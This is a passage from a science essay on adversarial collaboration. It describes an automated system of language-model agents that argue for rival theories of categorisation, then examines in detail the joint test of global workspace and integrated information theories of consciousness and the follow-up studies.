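The second proposal replaces the rival researchers with software, which only assisted them in the minority-faces study. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Suyog Chandramouli, George Kachergis and Akshay Jagadish describe a system they built in which language-model agents argue for the rival theories.

Each agent represents one theory. A separate program called GeCCo uses a language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, to write computer models that turn each theory into exact predictions. The system finds where these predictions differ most, and the agents propose experiments to test those differences. The system discards invalid proposals, runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain and updates the probability of each theory. The agents then interpret the result, criticise each other and may revise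 their parameters and auxiliary assumptions before the next round.

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true:

*expected gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after*

When two theories are equally probable, the uncertainty about which is right is one bit. If both predict the same answer, the experiment doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If one theory gives an answer a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%, a single response raises the favoured theory's probability to 90% and reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the reduction is only 0.03 bits.

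Chandramouli and his colleagues tested the system on three theories of how people sort things into categories. According to the Generalized Context Model (GCM), people compare a new item with examples they remember. Under RULEX, people use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. Under SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and add a cluster when an item surprises them. The researchers generated artificial data from one theory at a time and checked whether the system identified that theory. They also added noise by replacing up to 40% of the responses with random ones.

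| Theory that generated the data | How well the system identified it |
|---|---|
| GCM | Every time, at all noise levels |
| SUSTAIN | Reliably, except at the highest noise level |
| RULEX | Every time without noise, but not once more than 10% of responses were random |

Some decline is unavoidable. If 40% of responses are random between two options, the probabilities of 90% and 10% in the example become 74% and 26%, and the gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17. But noise alone would not explain why RULEX did so much worse than GCM. With noisy data from RULEX, the system tended to favour a wrong theory. Chandramouli and his colleagues suspect that GeCCo is biased towards writing models that resemble GCM and SUSTAIN.

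RULEX may therefore have lost because its advocate was worse, which is also a risk when a substitute stands in for an unwilling human rival. Chandramouli and his colleagues write that the system recovered the true theory with "weaker reliability in the hardest settings", which is generous, since RULEX also failed at moderate noise. The test was also easier than a real dispute, because the true theory was always one of the three candidates and simulated participants answered according to it. The system accepts models written by people, so a human proponent of RULEX could supply a better one. The researchers plan to use more realistic simulations of human behaviour next, and eventually real participants.

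## Integrated information against global workspace: the joint test of two theories of consciousness

The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a joint test of two theories of consciousness, which the rivals began planning in Seattle in March 2018. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the main results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

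The rivals use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as the feeling of pain or the sight of a rainbow. The brain also does a lot that nobody experiences, so a theory of consciousness should explain which brain activity goes with experience and why.

### The two theories

According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), many specialised circuits in the brain process sights and sounds unconsciously and at the same time. Information becomes conscious when it enters a network of neurons with long connections, which amplifies it and broadcasts it to distant parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, has a key role in this network. If the signal from a picture crosses a threshold, about a quarter of a second after the picture appears, it suddenly activates the whole network, which proponents call "ignition". People can fail to see a picture because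 its signal is too weak or because the network is busy with something else. The theory's proponent in the project was Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France.

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented, starts from five features that its proponents take to be true of every experience. For example, every experience is unified, so nobody sees the left and right halves of a room as two separate experiences. They infer from these features that the parts of a conscious physical system must act on one another as a whole. They measure this with a quantity called phi (Φ), which is high if dividing the system into separate parts would destroy much of its power to affect itself. Two groups of neurons with no connections between them have a combined phi of zero, because separating them changes nothing.

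IIT's proponents believe that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects inside the system with the highest phi. They think this system lies mainly in what they call the posterior "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, partly because of how neurons connect there. They therefore expect activity at the back of the brain to be enough for someone to see a face. According to GNWT, the signal must also reach the front.

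### Testing places instead of mathematics

Calculating phi exactly requires knowing how a system responds in every state it could be in. If 300 neurons can each either fire or not, they have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no experiment could produce them all. GNWT's core claim, about how information flows, is also hard to test directly. But both camps had said where in the brain to look, and neuroscientists can test that. GNWT's network also includes some areas behind the prefrontal cortex, so the team concentrated on the two regions where the theories differ most, the prefrontal cortex and the back of the cortex.

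The choice made the experiment possible, but it also let each camp keep its core idea if a prediction failed. Where each theory places consciousness is an auxiliary assumption of the kind Negro describes. If a prediction about the prefrontal cortex fails, Dehaene can move part of the workspace elsewhere and keep the idea of broadcasting. Tononi can likewise give up the hot zone and keep phi. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the results also affect other theories that place consciousness in the same regions. Some "higher-order" theories, for instance, hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see, so a failure to find that content there counts against them too.

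### Who did what

Three neutral researchers, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, designed the experiments with the theorists. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) describe two experiments in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. In the first, which produced the 2025 results, people see every picture clearly. In the second, a distracting task makes people miss some of the pictures.

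The proponents endorsed the predictions, and the group then preregistered them with the results that would count as a pass or a failure. Theory-neutral teams collected the data in seven laboratories in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China, and neutral researchers analysed it. The consortium and the two camps each wrote their own discussion, much as Mellers and colleagues had advised in 2001.

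The proponents were not quite completely separated from the data. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a web page that credits each contributor, lists Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site. She also advised on methods. This is a small flaw, because two other people collected the Wisconsin data and no proponent ran the analyses.

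### The experiment

Participants watched pictures of faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which are meaningless shapes that look like letters. There were 20 of each kind, and each one could face forwards, left or right. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen.

Before each block, the experimenters named two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. Letters and false fonts were then irrelevant to the task, though people still saw them. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, and the faces and objects were irrelevant. If a brain area's activity reflects what a person sees, it should differ between faces and objects in both kinds of block. If it reflects only what the person is looking for, it should differ only when faces and objects are relevant.

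The pictures were large, clear and at the centre of the screen. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, participants spotted 97% of the targets and gave false alarms on about 1.5% of the other pictures. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were also conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

Most earlier experiments compared pictures that people saw with pictures they missed. That comparison mixes consciousness with other things that happen when people notice something, such as making a decision or forming a memory. Showing only visible pictures avoids this problem, but then the experiment can't separate seeing a picture from processing it unconsciously. Finding the activity that a theory predicts is therefore weak support for the theory. Failing to find it is more informative, because everyone saw the pictures and, according to the theory, the activity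 is necessary for seeing.

The team used three recording methods because each has a different weakness.

| Method | What it records | Main weakness | People tested | People in the main analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain | Too slow to follow events within a second | 120 | 73 |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head, with millisecond timing | Blurs where the activity comes from | 102 | 65 |
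| Intracranial electrodes | Electrical activity inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, whose surgeons had implanted the electrodes for medical reasons | Covers only the places that doctors needed to monitor | 34 | 31 or fewer |

The numbers in the last column are smaller partly because the team set aside about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to tune its analysis. It then preregistered the tuned analysis and ran it on the other two thirds. In its 2023 protocol, the team had planned to split the data in half.

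The team did not split the electrode data, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare and the pandemic had slowed recruitment. It had hoped for 50 patients and got 34. It also kept three whose task performance fell slightly short of the preregistered standard. Some of the most important findings come from the electrodes, and the team had no untouched set of patients on which to check them.

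### Can the picture be read from the brain?

The team used a decoding test to find out whether a brain region holds information about what a person sees. They trained a computer program on some trials to tell, from the activity in that region alone, whether the person was looking at a face or an object, and then tested it on other trials. To check that the results did not depend on the task, they trained the program on blocks in which faces and objects were irrelevant and tested it on blocks in which they were targets, and then did the reverse.

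GNWT predicted that the prefrontal cortex holds the content of experience. IIT predicted that decoding works best at the back of the brain and that adding the prefrontal cortex does not improve it. For a theory to pass, researchers had to be able to decode from its own region both a picture's category, in at least one pairing such as faces and objects, and the picture's orientation, for at least one kind of picture. Orientation was never relevant to the task.

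| Accuracy of the program | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object, electrodes (chance 50%) | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Face or object, fMRI (chance 50%) | About 75% | About 60% |
| Direction of a face, electrodes (chance 33%) | About 95% | Not above chance |
| Direction of a face, fMRI (chance 33%) | About 45% | Not above chance |
| Direction of a face, MEG (chance 33%) | About 75% | About 35% |

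MEG also distinguished faces from objects in both regions. The percentages are not comparable between methods, partly because the team averaged several trials for some methods, but the two regions clearly differed. In the electrode data, activity in the back of the cortex indicated the category for roughly as long as the picture was visible, while prefrontal activity indicated it for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

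The category result favours GNWT, since the prefrontal cortex held the information even when participants did not need it for the task. The orientation result does not, because only MEG detected a trace of orientation at the front of the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues warn that a strong signal from the back may have leaked into the prefrontal estimate.

The evidence that the prefrontal cortex carries no information about orientation is moderate. In the electrode data, the Bayes factors for "no information" were between 5.1 and 8.7, which would raise someone's confidence in that claim from 50% to between 84% and 90%. In the fMRI data, between 34% and 55% of the small volumes of prefrontal tissue supported "no information", at most 9% supported the opposite, and the rest were inconclusive.

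The consortium argues that its methods were sensitive enough because they detected categories in the same region. This is only partly reassuring, since a face and a teapot differ much more than a face and the same face turned by 30 degrees, and even the category signal was weaker at the front than at the back. The team also had no recordings from single neurons, so it could have missed a fine-grained code. If the absence is real, it is a problem for GNWT, because people plainly saw which way the faces pointed. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract content such as categories.

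IIT passed the decoding test, but a failure would have counted little against it. The preregistration treated decoding as non-critical for IIT, because the theory concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an outside observer can extract from it. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the brain did not improve decoding. In the electrode data, the Bayes factor against any improvement in telling faces from objects was about 19,000, but decoding from the back of the brain alone was already more than 95% accurate, which left almost no room to improve. Decoding of face orientation in MEG had more room to improve, and there the Bayes factor was only 3.3. The result is also consistent with GNWT, because its workspace passes information on without adding any.

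### What happens while an experience lasts?

The theories differ most on what the brain does while a person keeps looking at the same picture. According to IIT, an experience is identical to a physical structure, so the structure must last as long as the experience. IIT's proponents therefore predicted that activity at the back of the brain would continue until the picture disappeared.

GNWT's workspace ignites only when there is something new to report. It should respond 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and then go quiet, while the brain stores the content in a silent form, perhaps as temporary changes in the connections between neurons. When a blank screen replaces the picture, the experience changes and the workspace should ignite again. The person's experience could still be continuous, lasting from one update to the next.

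The team could separate these predictions by varying how long each picture was shown. The table shows which theory predicts activity in its own region at each moment after the first response.

| Time since the picture appeared | Picture lasts 0.5 s | Picture lasts 1.0 s | Picture lasts 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 s | GNWT | IIT | IIT |
| 1.3 to 1.5 s | Neither | GNWT | IIT |
| 1.8 to 2.0 s | Neither | Neither | GNWT |

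Under the preregistration, IIT would be challenged if the back of the cortex showed no lasting activity that tracked the picture's duration, or no lasting information about its content. GNWT would be challenged if the prefrontal cortex did not respond at both the start and the end of the picture. A result for one feature, such as category, was enough to pass.

The clearest evidence came from electrodes that measured "high gamma" activity, fluctuations of 70 to 150 cycles a second that track how much nearby neurons fire. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 194 picked up a response to the pictures, and 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was visible. Twelve of the 25, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every kind of picture. The other 13 did so only for certain categories, mostly faces.

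The team also compared the pattern of activity across all the electrodes at each moment with the pattern at every other moment. The patterns for faces and objects in the back of the brain stayed distinct for as long as the longest-shown pictures were on screen, as IIT's proponents had predicted. Information about which object a person was looking at also lasted.

IIT therefore met its criterion, but narrowly. Only 4% of the electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture was shown, including just eight of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Most of the others responded briefly when the picture appeared. Information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, although the face stayed in view, pointing the same way. The result is also not distinctive to IIT, because a theory that bases visual experience on local feedback within the visual cortex may predict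 it too. Even someone with no theory of consciousness might expect a few visual areas to stay active while a picture is visible.

GNWT's prediction of a prefrontal response at both the start and the end of a picture's display failed. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted response at both points. The pattern comparison also went against the theory, since activity patterns for faces and objects were distinct in the prefrontal cortex at the start but not at the end.

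This is the strongest null result in the study, because the team could show that its method works. The same analysis found the predicted pattern in 10 electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal electrodes responded well to the start of the same pictures. The pattern could still exist at a few prefrontal sites, but if one in 40 responsive sites had it, the chance of finding none among the 123 would be about 4%. This calculation assumes that the electrodes are independent, which they are not, because each patient had many of them.

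Further analyses gave GNWT little support. An exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both the start and the end of the picture, but after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory allows. The team also looked for an earlier response at the end of the picture, selected the most informative electrodes, and aligned all the trials to the moment the picture vanished, but none of these analyses revealed the missing ignition.

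MEG was much less useful. In the gamma band, none of the theory-based models fitted the data well in either region. In slower rhythms, a pattern like the one GNWT predicts appeared in part of the frontal cortex, but it depended on the analysis settings and could have been signal leaking from the back of the brain. The maintenance result therefore depends almost entirely on about 30 epilepsy patients.

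The wording of the prediction also leaves some doubt about whether GNWT requires ignition when a picture disappears. In the 2023 protocol, Melloni and colleagues wrote that GNWT predicts ignition after the start of a picture "and possibly also" at its end. Elsewhere they expected it at the end only if people consciously detect that the picture has gone. By 2025 the prediction required a response at the end. Ferrante and colleagues reasonably reply that the change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace ought to register somehow. But a proponent of GNWT could still blame the missing response on the auxiliary assumption that people consciously detected the picture's disappearance.

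### Do the right areas work together?

The theories also differ about which brain areas should communicate. IIT's proponents predicted lasting synchrony between areas that specialise in faces or objects and the early visual areas V1 and V2, which process basic image features. This synchrony would be in the gamma range, at high frequencies associated with firing neurons. GNWT predicts a brief burst of synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears. The preregistration made this a critical test for both theories.

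The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). Two areas are in synchrony if their rhythms keep the same timing relative to each other from one trial to the next. Let *θⱼ* be the difference in phase between the two areas on trial *j*, meaning how far one rhythm is ahead of the other in its cycle. Then:

*PPC = the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k*

If one rhythm is always 30 degrees ahead, the gap doesn't differ between any two trials, so every cosine is 1 and PPC is 1. If the gap varies at random from trial to trial, the cosines cancel out and PPC is about 0. The team then checked whether PPC for a face area was higher when people saw faces than when they saw objects, and the reverse for an object area.

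Neither theory passed the synchrony test. In the electrode data, the specialised areas synchronised with V1 and V2, but only early, for less than 0.75 seconds and at low frequencies. Most of this came from both areas reacting to the picture at the same moment. The electrodes showed no synchrony of the predicted kind between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex. MEG showed early, low-frequency synchrony with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but this was again mostly a shared reaction to the picture. In the gamma range, MEG provided no support for either theory.

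The team then tried dynamic functional connectivity, a measure it had not preregistered for this purpose. The measure tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, and it depends less on exact phase, which is hard to estimate from recordings that pool many neurons. In the electrode data, it showed connections between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas, in the gamma range and at the time GNWT predicts. It also showed connections between object areas and V1 and V2, but these were brief, contrary to IIT. In an fMRI analysis, the main face area was connected with V1, V2 and part of the prefrontal cortex, which is consistent with both theories. The analysis found no such connections for the object area.

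Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony "the most direct challenge" to IIT, but the electrode data behind it are thin. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and in the exploratory analysis the tests involving V1 and V2 used four patients each. The Bayes factors for the absence of the predicted synchrony ranged from 1.15 to 4.9. The lower figure would raise someone's confidence that the synchrony is absent from 50% to only 53%. MEG covers the whole head and gave Bayes factors above 3, but it blurs signals from neighbouring areas. fMRI locates V1 and V2 well but is too slow to show gamma rhythms or whether a connection lasts. The prediction failed under the agreed rules, but data from better-placed electrodes could still reverse that result.

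GNWT's evidence has the opposite weakness. The prefrontal cortex had plenty of electrodes, but the preregistered measure found no synchrony, with Bayes factors of 2.6 to 5.3 favouring its absence. The result that supports GNWT came from an analysis the team chose after seeing this. That analysis may well be the better measure, and it did not support IIT either, but its finding remains a hypothesis for the next study to test.

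### Adding up the results

| Prediction | Preregistered weight | Passes if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT: content at the back | Not critical | Category and orientation are decodable there, and adding the prefrontal cortex does not help | Passed |
| GNWT: content in the prefrontal cortex | Critical | Category and orientation are both decodable there | Category passed; orientation found only weakly, in MEG |
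| IIT: lasting activity and content at the back | Critical for both activity and content | Both last as long as the picture, for at least one feature | Passed for category; orientation did not last |
| GNWT: ignition in the prefrontal cortex at the start and end | Activity was the main measure; content was not critical | A response occurs at both times | Failed; response at the start only |
| IIT: lasting synchrony at the back | Critical | Face or object areas stay in gamma synchrony with V1 and V2 | Failed |
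| GNWT: brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex | Critical | Face or object areas synchronise with it at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Failed on the preregistered measure; found with an exploratory one |

IIT did better by count, passing two of its three predictions while GNWT passed none completely. But IIT shares those two predictions with other theories, and the one it failed, on synchrony, is its most distinctive. GNWT's failure on what happens when the picture disappears is better established than IIT's failure on synchrony, because the measurements were better.

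The criteria were also lenient. Ferrante and colleagues explain that a theory could usually avoid failure with evidence for any one of the tested features. IIT would have failed the maintenance test if the rivals had required every feature to last. GNWT would have failed the decoding test outright if they had not accepted evidence from MEG alone.

The consortium names no winner. It invites readers to weigh the evidence themselves and says the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results from different predictions and recording methods. The preregistration labelled some predictions as more important than others, but nobody had specified how much each result should change anyone's confidence. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston's proposed running tally of evidence would require those numbers.

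## How the consciousness rivals read the result, and the tests that followed

The rivals interpreted the same data differently, even though they had seven years, from the planning meeting in March 2018 to publication in April 2025, to work out what they thought the experiment could show.

### From Seattle to *Nature*

When the rivals first met in Seattle, neither side had specified which brain areas its theory was about. In 2021 the neutral researchers drew up a list from earlier studies, found it too coarse while tuning their analysis, and asked the proponents for a finer one. The proponents sent theirs in December 2021, and the group approved the final version in June 2022. By then the consortium had shared some early results internally, so a proponent could in principle have picked areas that looked promising. Ferrante and colleagues report that the proponents' final areas matched the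 original list, and that the main tests came only afterwards.

The team presented the results in New York in June 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) compares the event to the announcement of a sports result, though neither theory won outright. The first version of the paper, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness* (2023), went online on 26 June.

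Christof Koch also settled a bet on stage in New York. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers had bet him a crate of wine that science would still not have located consciousness in the brain 25 years later. Koch conceded the bet without giving up IIT. He handed over a bottle of Madeira, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth recounts in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025).

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated IIT as a leading theory, and argued that the experiment had tested only add-on claims that many other theories share. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne calls this a "particularly low point" in an often acrimonious debate. In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, critics repeated the charge and IIT's proponents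 described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. Seth and Àlex Gómez-Marín thought the charge unwarranted but also criticised the proponents' defence.

The experiment gives some support to Seth's side. IIT's proponents had said that a lack of lasting synchrony would count against their theory, and they published the result when the synchrony did not appear. But the critics are right that the experiment did not test the mathematics of phi, so IIT's claims about the brain are easier to defend as science than its claim about what consciousness is.

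### What the proponents wrote

The table shows how the two camps answered the main challenges in the discussions they published with the *Nature* paper, and whether the rules they had agreed to allowed each answer.

| Challenge | Proponents' reply | Did the agreed rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| IIT: no lasting gamma synchrony at the back of the brain | Accept that the prediction was not confirmed; question the measurement; suggest a slower rhythm | Partly. The choice of electrodes departed from the plan, but the plan specified gamma |
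| IIT: information about orientation faded after half a second | Blame small eye movements and sparse electrodes | IIT did not need a reply, since it had passed on category |
| GNWT: little or no orientation information in the prefrontal cortex | Question the measurement; doubt that people were aware of orientation | No. Orientation was part of the test |
| GNWT: no ignition when the picture disappeared | Accept that this is a challenge; drop the assumption that people noticed the ending | Partly. The 2023 protocol made this assumption explicit, but the final criteria required a response |
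| GNWT: no synchrony on the preregistered measure | Rely on the exploratory measure | No, although the neutral team ran that analysis itself |

Melanie Boly, Koch and Giulio Tononi concluded that the results support IIT's overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and recordings alone cannot show what people would have experienced without it. Stanislas Dehaene raised the same limitation about the whole experiment, and both camps want experiments that interfere with the brain directly.

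The IIT camp's best objection concerns the electrodes in the synchrony test. The preregistration called for face- or object-selective electrodes that stayed active through three time windows, but the team dropped this requirement because too few electrodes met it. Boly and her colleagues argue that the final set therefore included many sites unlikely to contribute to the experience. Ferrante and colleagues answer that the result was similar when they kept only the active electrodes, although this check used even fewer electrodes.

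The suggestion about slower rhythms helps IIT less. The low-frequency synchrony that the team found ended before the pictures disappeared, so it does not support the claim that synchrony lasts as long as the experience either. Dropping the gamma prediction would also be a problem for IIT, because its proponents had theoretical reasons for choosing it. They expected parts of the brain that jointly specify one experience to share causes and effects, and therefore to fire in synchrony.

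The eye-movement explanation is testable. People made more tiny eye movements after the first half-second, which would move the picture to different neurons in the early visual areas. But information about which object a person saw lasted, so IIT's supporters also have to explain why the eye movements would have disrupted one kind of information and not the other.

Dehaene emphasised that the prefrontal cortex responded to irrelevant pictures, with different patterns for different categories, whatever the picture's duration. IIT had not predicted this. He considered the positive findings more important than the null ones because a prefrontal code may be spread over millions of intermingled neurons, whose signals large electrodes and scanners blur together. This is a reasonable explanation for the missing orientation signal, but a weaker one for the missing response when the picture disappeared,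 since the same electrodes had responded strongly when it appeared.

Dehaene made a different argument about the moment each picture disappeared. The experiment rested on the assumption that people consciously saw each picture for as long as it was displayed. He now thinks they probably noticed it briefly and then thought about something else, because its disappearance never mattered to the task. He suggests making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having the object slide behind a screen.

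If Dehaene is right, people must have missed most of the endings. If they noticed one ending in three, and each one they noticed produced a full ignition, the average response at the end would be about a third of full size, and some of the 123 responsive prefrontal electrodes should probably have shown it. People may well have missed that many in a long, repetitive session, but nobody measured it. Dehaene proposes asking participants how long they remained aware of each picture. Until someone does, he can attribute a brief prefrontal response to awareness that ended early.

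A later response from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, goes further and claims that several analyses validate key predictions of GNWT. One such prediction is ignition in a "predicted time-window" of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the picture appears. The rivals, including GNWT's proponents, had preregistered 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Earlier work on the theory may justify the wider window, but that window is much easier to hit.

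Koch had described this kind of behaviour in a podcast accompanying Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science & Better Scientists* (2024). He said that when data conflict with their theory, scientists "go out of our way to invent all sorts of reasons" why the data can't be right. In the same podcast, Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, said that proponents agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds, but that she had since learned that changing them was neither necessary nor even desirable, because science is a process.

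### Peripheral predictions, too many theories

Seth regrets that the predictions did not test either theory's core claims, but considers this necessary to make the theories comparable at all. Dehaene complained that it affected the two theories unequally. He argued that any physiologist would have expected visual areas to stay active while a picture is visible, since neurons there respond selectively even under anaesthesia. GNWT also predicts this activity, but as unconscious processing. The later workspace response adds that GNWT's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which an experiment with only visible pictures could not test.

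In an essay in FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science* (2023), a critic made an earlier version of the complaint. He called the origin of the predictions idiosyncratic and asked how one experiment can decide between theories with radically different metaphysical starting points. But he also wrote that nobody would be having the discussion without the project.

The consortium replies that it set out to challenge the theories rather than confirm them, and concedes that the successful predictions are not evidence for either theory specifically. A camp that answers a failure by changing where its theory operates in the brain still loses something, because the theory gave reasons for the original location. If such failures continue, the consortium would regard the theory as degenerating in Lakatos's sense. This is a good answer for the synchrony prediction,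 which follows fairly directly from IIT. It is less convincing for the brain response that GNWT predicts when the picture disappears, since a proponent can drop that prediction and keep the idea of broadcasting.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, think the problem lies in what researchers measure. Several theories make the same prediction about the same quantity, so a result that contradicts one contradicts them all. They want tests for which the theories predict opposite outcomes, which also rules out measuring quantities that no theory mentions. Their criticism applies to the prefrontal predictions but not to IIT's more distinctive prediction about synchrony.

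Another possibility is that the theories describe different things. In Mudrik (2025), proponents of five theories, including Dehaene and Boly, jointly discuss whether their theories examine the same phenomenon. They describe that debate as intense and the field as polarised. If GNWT explains how people gain access to information and IIT explains what experience feels like, both could be true, and a contest between them would be partly a mistake. Their predictions about where and when the brain responds would still conflict.

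A more practical objection is that there are too many theories to test this way. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, point out that each project costs millions of dollars, takes years, and covers only a few of more than two dozen theories. They also doubt that such projects eliminate theories, because researchers normally revise a theory when new evidence comes in. Bayne and Seth's 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and testing every pair would take 231 projects. If each project eliminated one theory, 21 projects would leave only one, but the first project eliminated none.

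Some theories share predictions, which makes them hard to separate but also lets one project test several. For example, an experiment that rules out a detailed prefrontal code for everything we see would count against both GNWT and some higher-order theories. The funding also paid for a large open dataset that other researchers can reanalyse. Three members of the consortium discussed their work on a podcast for The Transmitter (2025), and one hoped that it would lead to new projects. Whether the cost was justified depends partly on whether it does. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that the method can help refine individual theories, though its funders hoped it would eliminate some.

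### INTREPID: scoring predictions by confidence

Templeton funded five of these projects, and by September 2025 only the first had published results, according to Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues. INTREPID, the second to describe its tests in detail, compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism and active inference. Neurorepresentationalism, which the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz represents, belongs to a family of theories that treat perception as the brain's best prediction about the world. Karl Friston's active inference theory holds that what a person consciously sees can change only when they actively look or attend in order to reduce their uncertainty.

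The INTREPID team published its plan for testing active inference in December 2025, as *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. The experiment uses an illusion in which people stop seeing a stationary spot near the edge of vision because a pattern is moving around it. In the active condition, participants move their eyes to where the spot was and press a button when they see it again. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display moves across their view, replaying the eye movements from the active trials. The eye receives the same images in both conditions, so a difference in when the spot reappears should come from moving the eyes.

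Friston's theory firmly predicts that the spot reappears sooner in the active condition. If it reappears at the same time or later, the team will count that as strong evidence against the theory. A second experiment removes the spot as it approaches the centre of vision, at a setting that hides it from passive viewers, and tests whether active viewers still see it. Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena are running both experiments and will analyse the data separately.

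The other two theories allow that eye movements can affect experience, so their proponents predict either the same result or no difference, with less confidence. The test could therefore hurt Friston's theory much more than help it, while a rival who hedges risks little. Suppose, for illustration, that Friston gives faster reappearance a 95% probability and a rival gives it 60%. If it happens, the result favours Friston's theory by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the rival's theory by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1.

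The team is responding by running several experiments, each built around a different theory, and combining them in a single Bayesian analysis that takes account of each proponent's stated confidence. It asks readers not to judge the theories until all the experiments are finished. A proponent who hedges everywhere will gain little when others' predictions fail, and will have to commit to a prediction in the experiment built around their own theory. The analysis will supply the numbers that the first consortium lacked. But Friston also helped devise the scoring scheme, so it matters that the laboratories and the teams of all three theory leaders will cross-check the analyses.

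The experiment built around IIT addresses some of the complaints about peripheral predictions. Every eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't notice a hole there. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), IIT predicts that differences in how neurons are connected should distort the experience of space even where the neurons are inactive. This prediction follows from IIT's central claim that a system's structure determines its experience, and few other theories would have reason to make it, so the result should be a better test of IIT than activity in the visual cortex was.

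In April 2025 Seth, who has a minor role in INTREPID, told readers to expect results soon. Data collection was still under way according to the December protocol, and no results appear to have come out by October 2026.

### Monkeys and mice

The other follow-up adapts the first experiment for animals, where researchers can record from single neurons and switch brain areas off. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to show macaques and mice clear pictures, or play them sounds, while the animals respond only to certain targets. They will disturb the prefrontal cortex with electrical stimulation in the monkeys and silence it with light in the mice. Koch and Tononi are co-authors, as is Lionel Naccache, a proponent of GNWT.

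The protocol, published in February 2026, changes GNWT's predictions. Ignition when a stimulus ends is now "not a direct prediction", because it should occur only if the animal is aware of the ending, so GNWT can pass the timing test without such ignition. In the first project, GNWT predicted that the workspace would go quiet after ignition and store the content silently while the stimulus lasted. It now predicts that the workspace will keep the content active for as long as the individual is conscious of it.

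These revisions fit Dehaene's reading of the human data, and it is better for GNWT's proponents to write them down before the animal data arrive than afterwards. But they make the timing test harder to fail. If prefrontal activity lasts as long as the stimulus, proponents can say the animal was aware of it throughout, and if the activity fades, they can say its awareness faded. Only a separate measure of how long awareness lasts could rule out one of these explanations, and mice can't describe their experience.

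The experiments on the prefrontal cortex are more promising, since they test what recordings alone could not. GNWT passes if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how accurately a program can identify the stimulus from activity in the parietal cortex of the monkeys, and lowers that accuracy in the mice. IIT passes if the program can still identify the stimulus from the parietal or sensory areas. Both theories would pass if, for example, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% where guessing would give 50%.

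Dehaene's argument about anaesthesia exposes a further weakness in IIT's criterion. A program may be able to identify a picture from the visual cortex of an animal that is not conscious of it, so identifying the picture would not show that the animal still had the experience. Finding that silencing the prefrontal cortex made no difference at all would be stronger evidence against GNWT.

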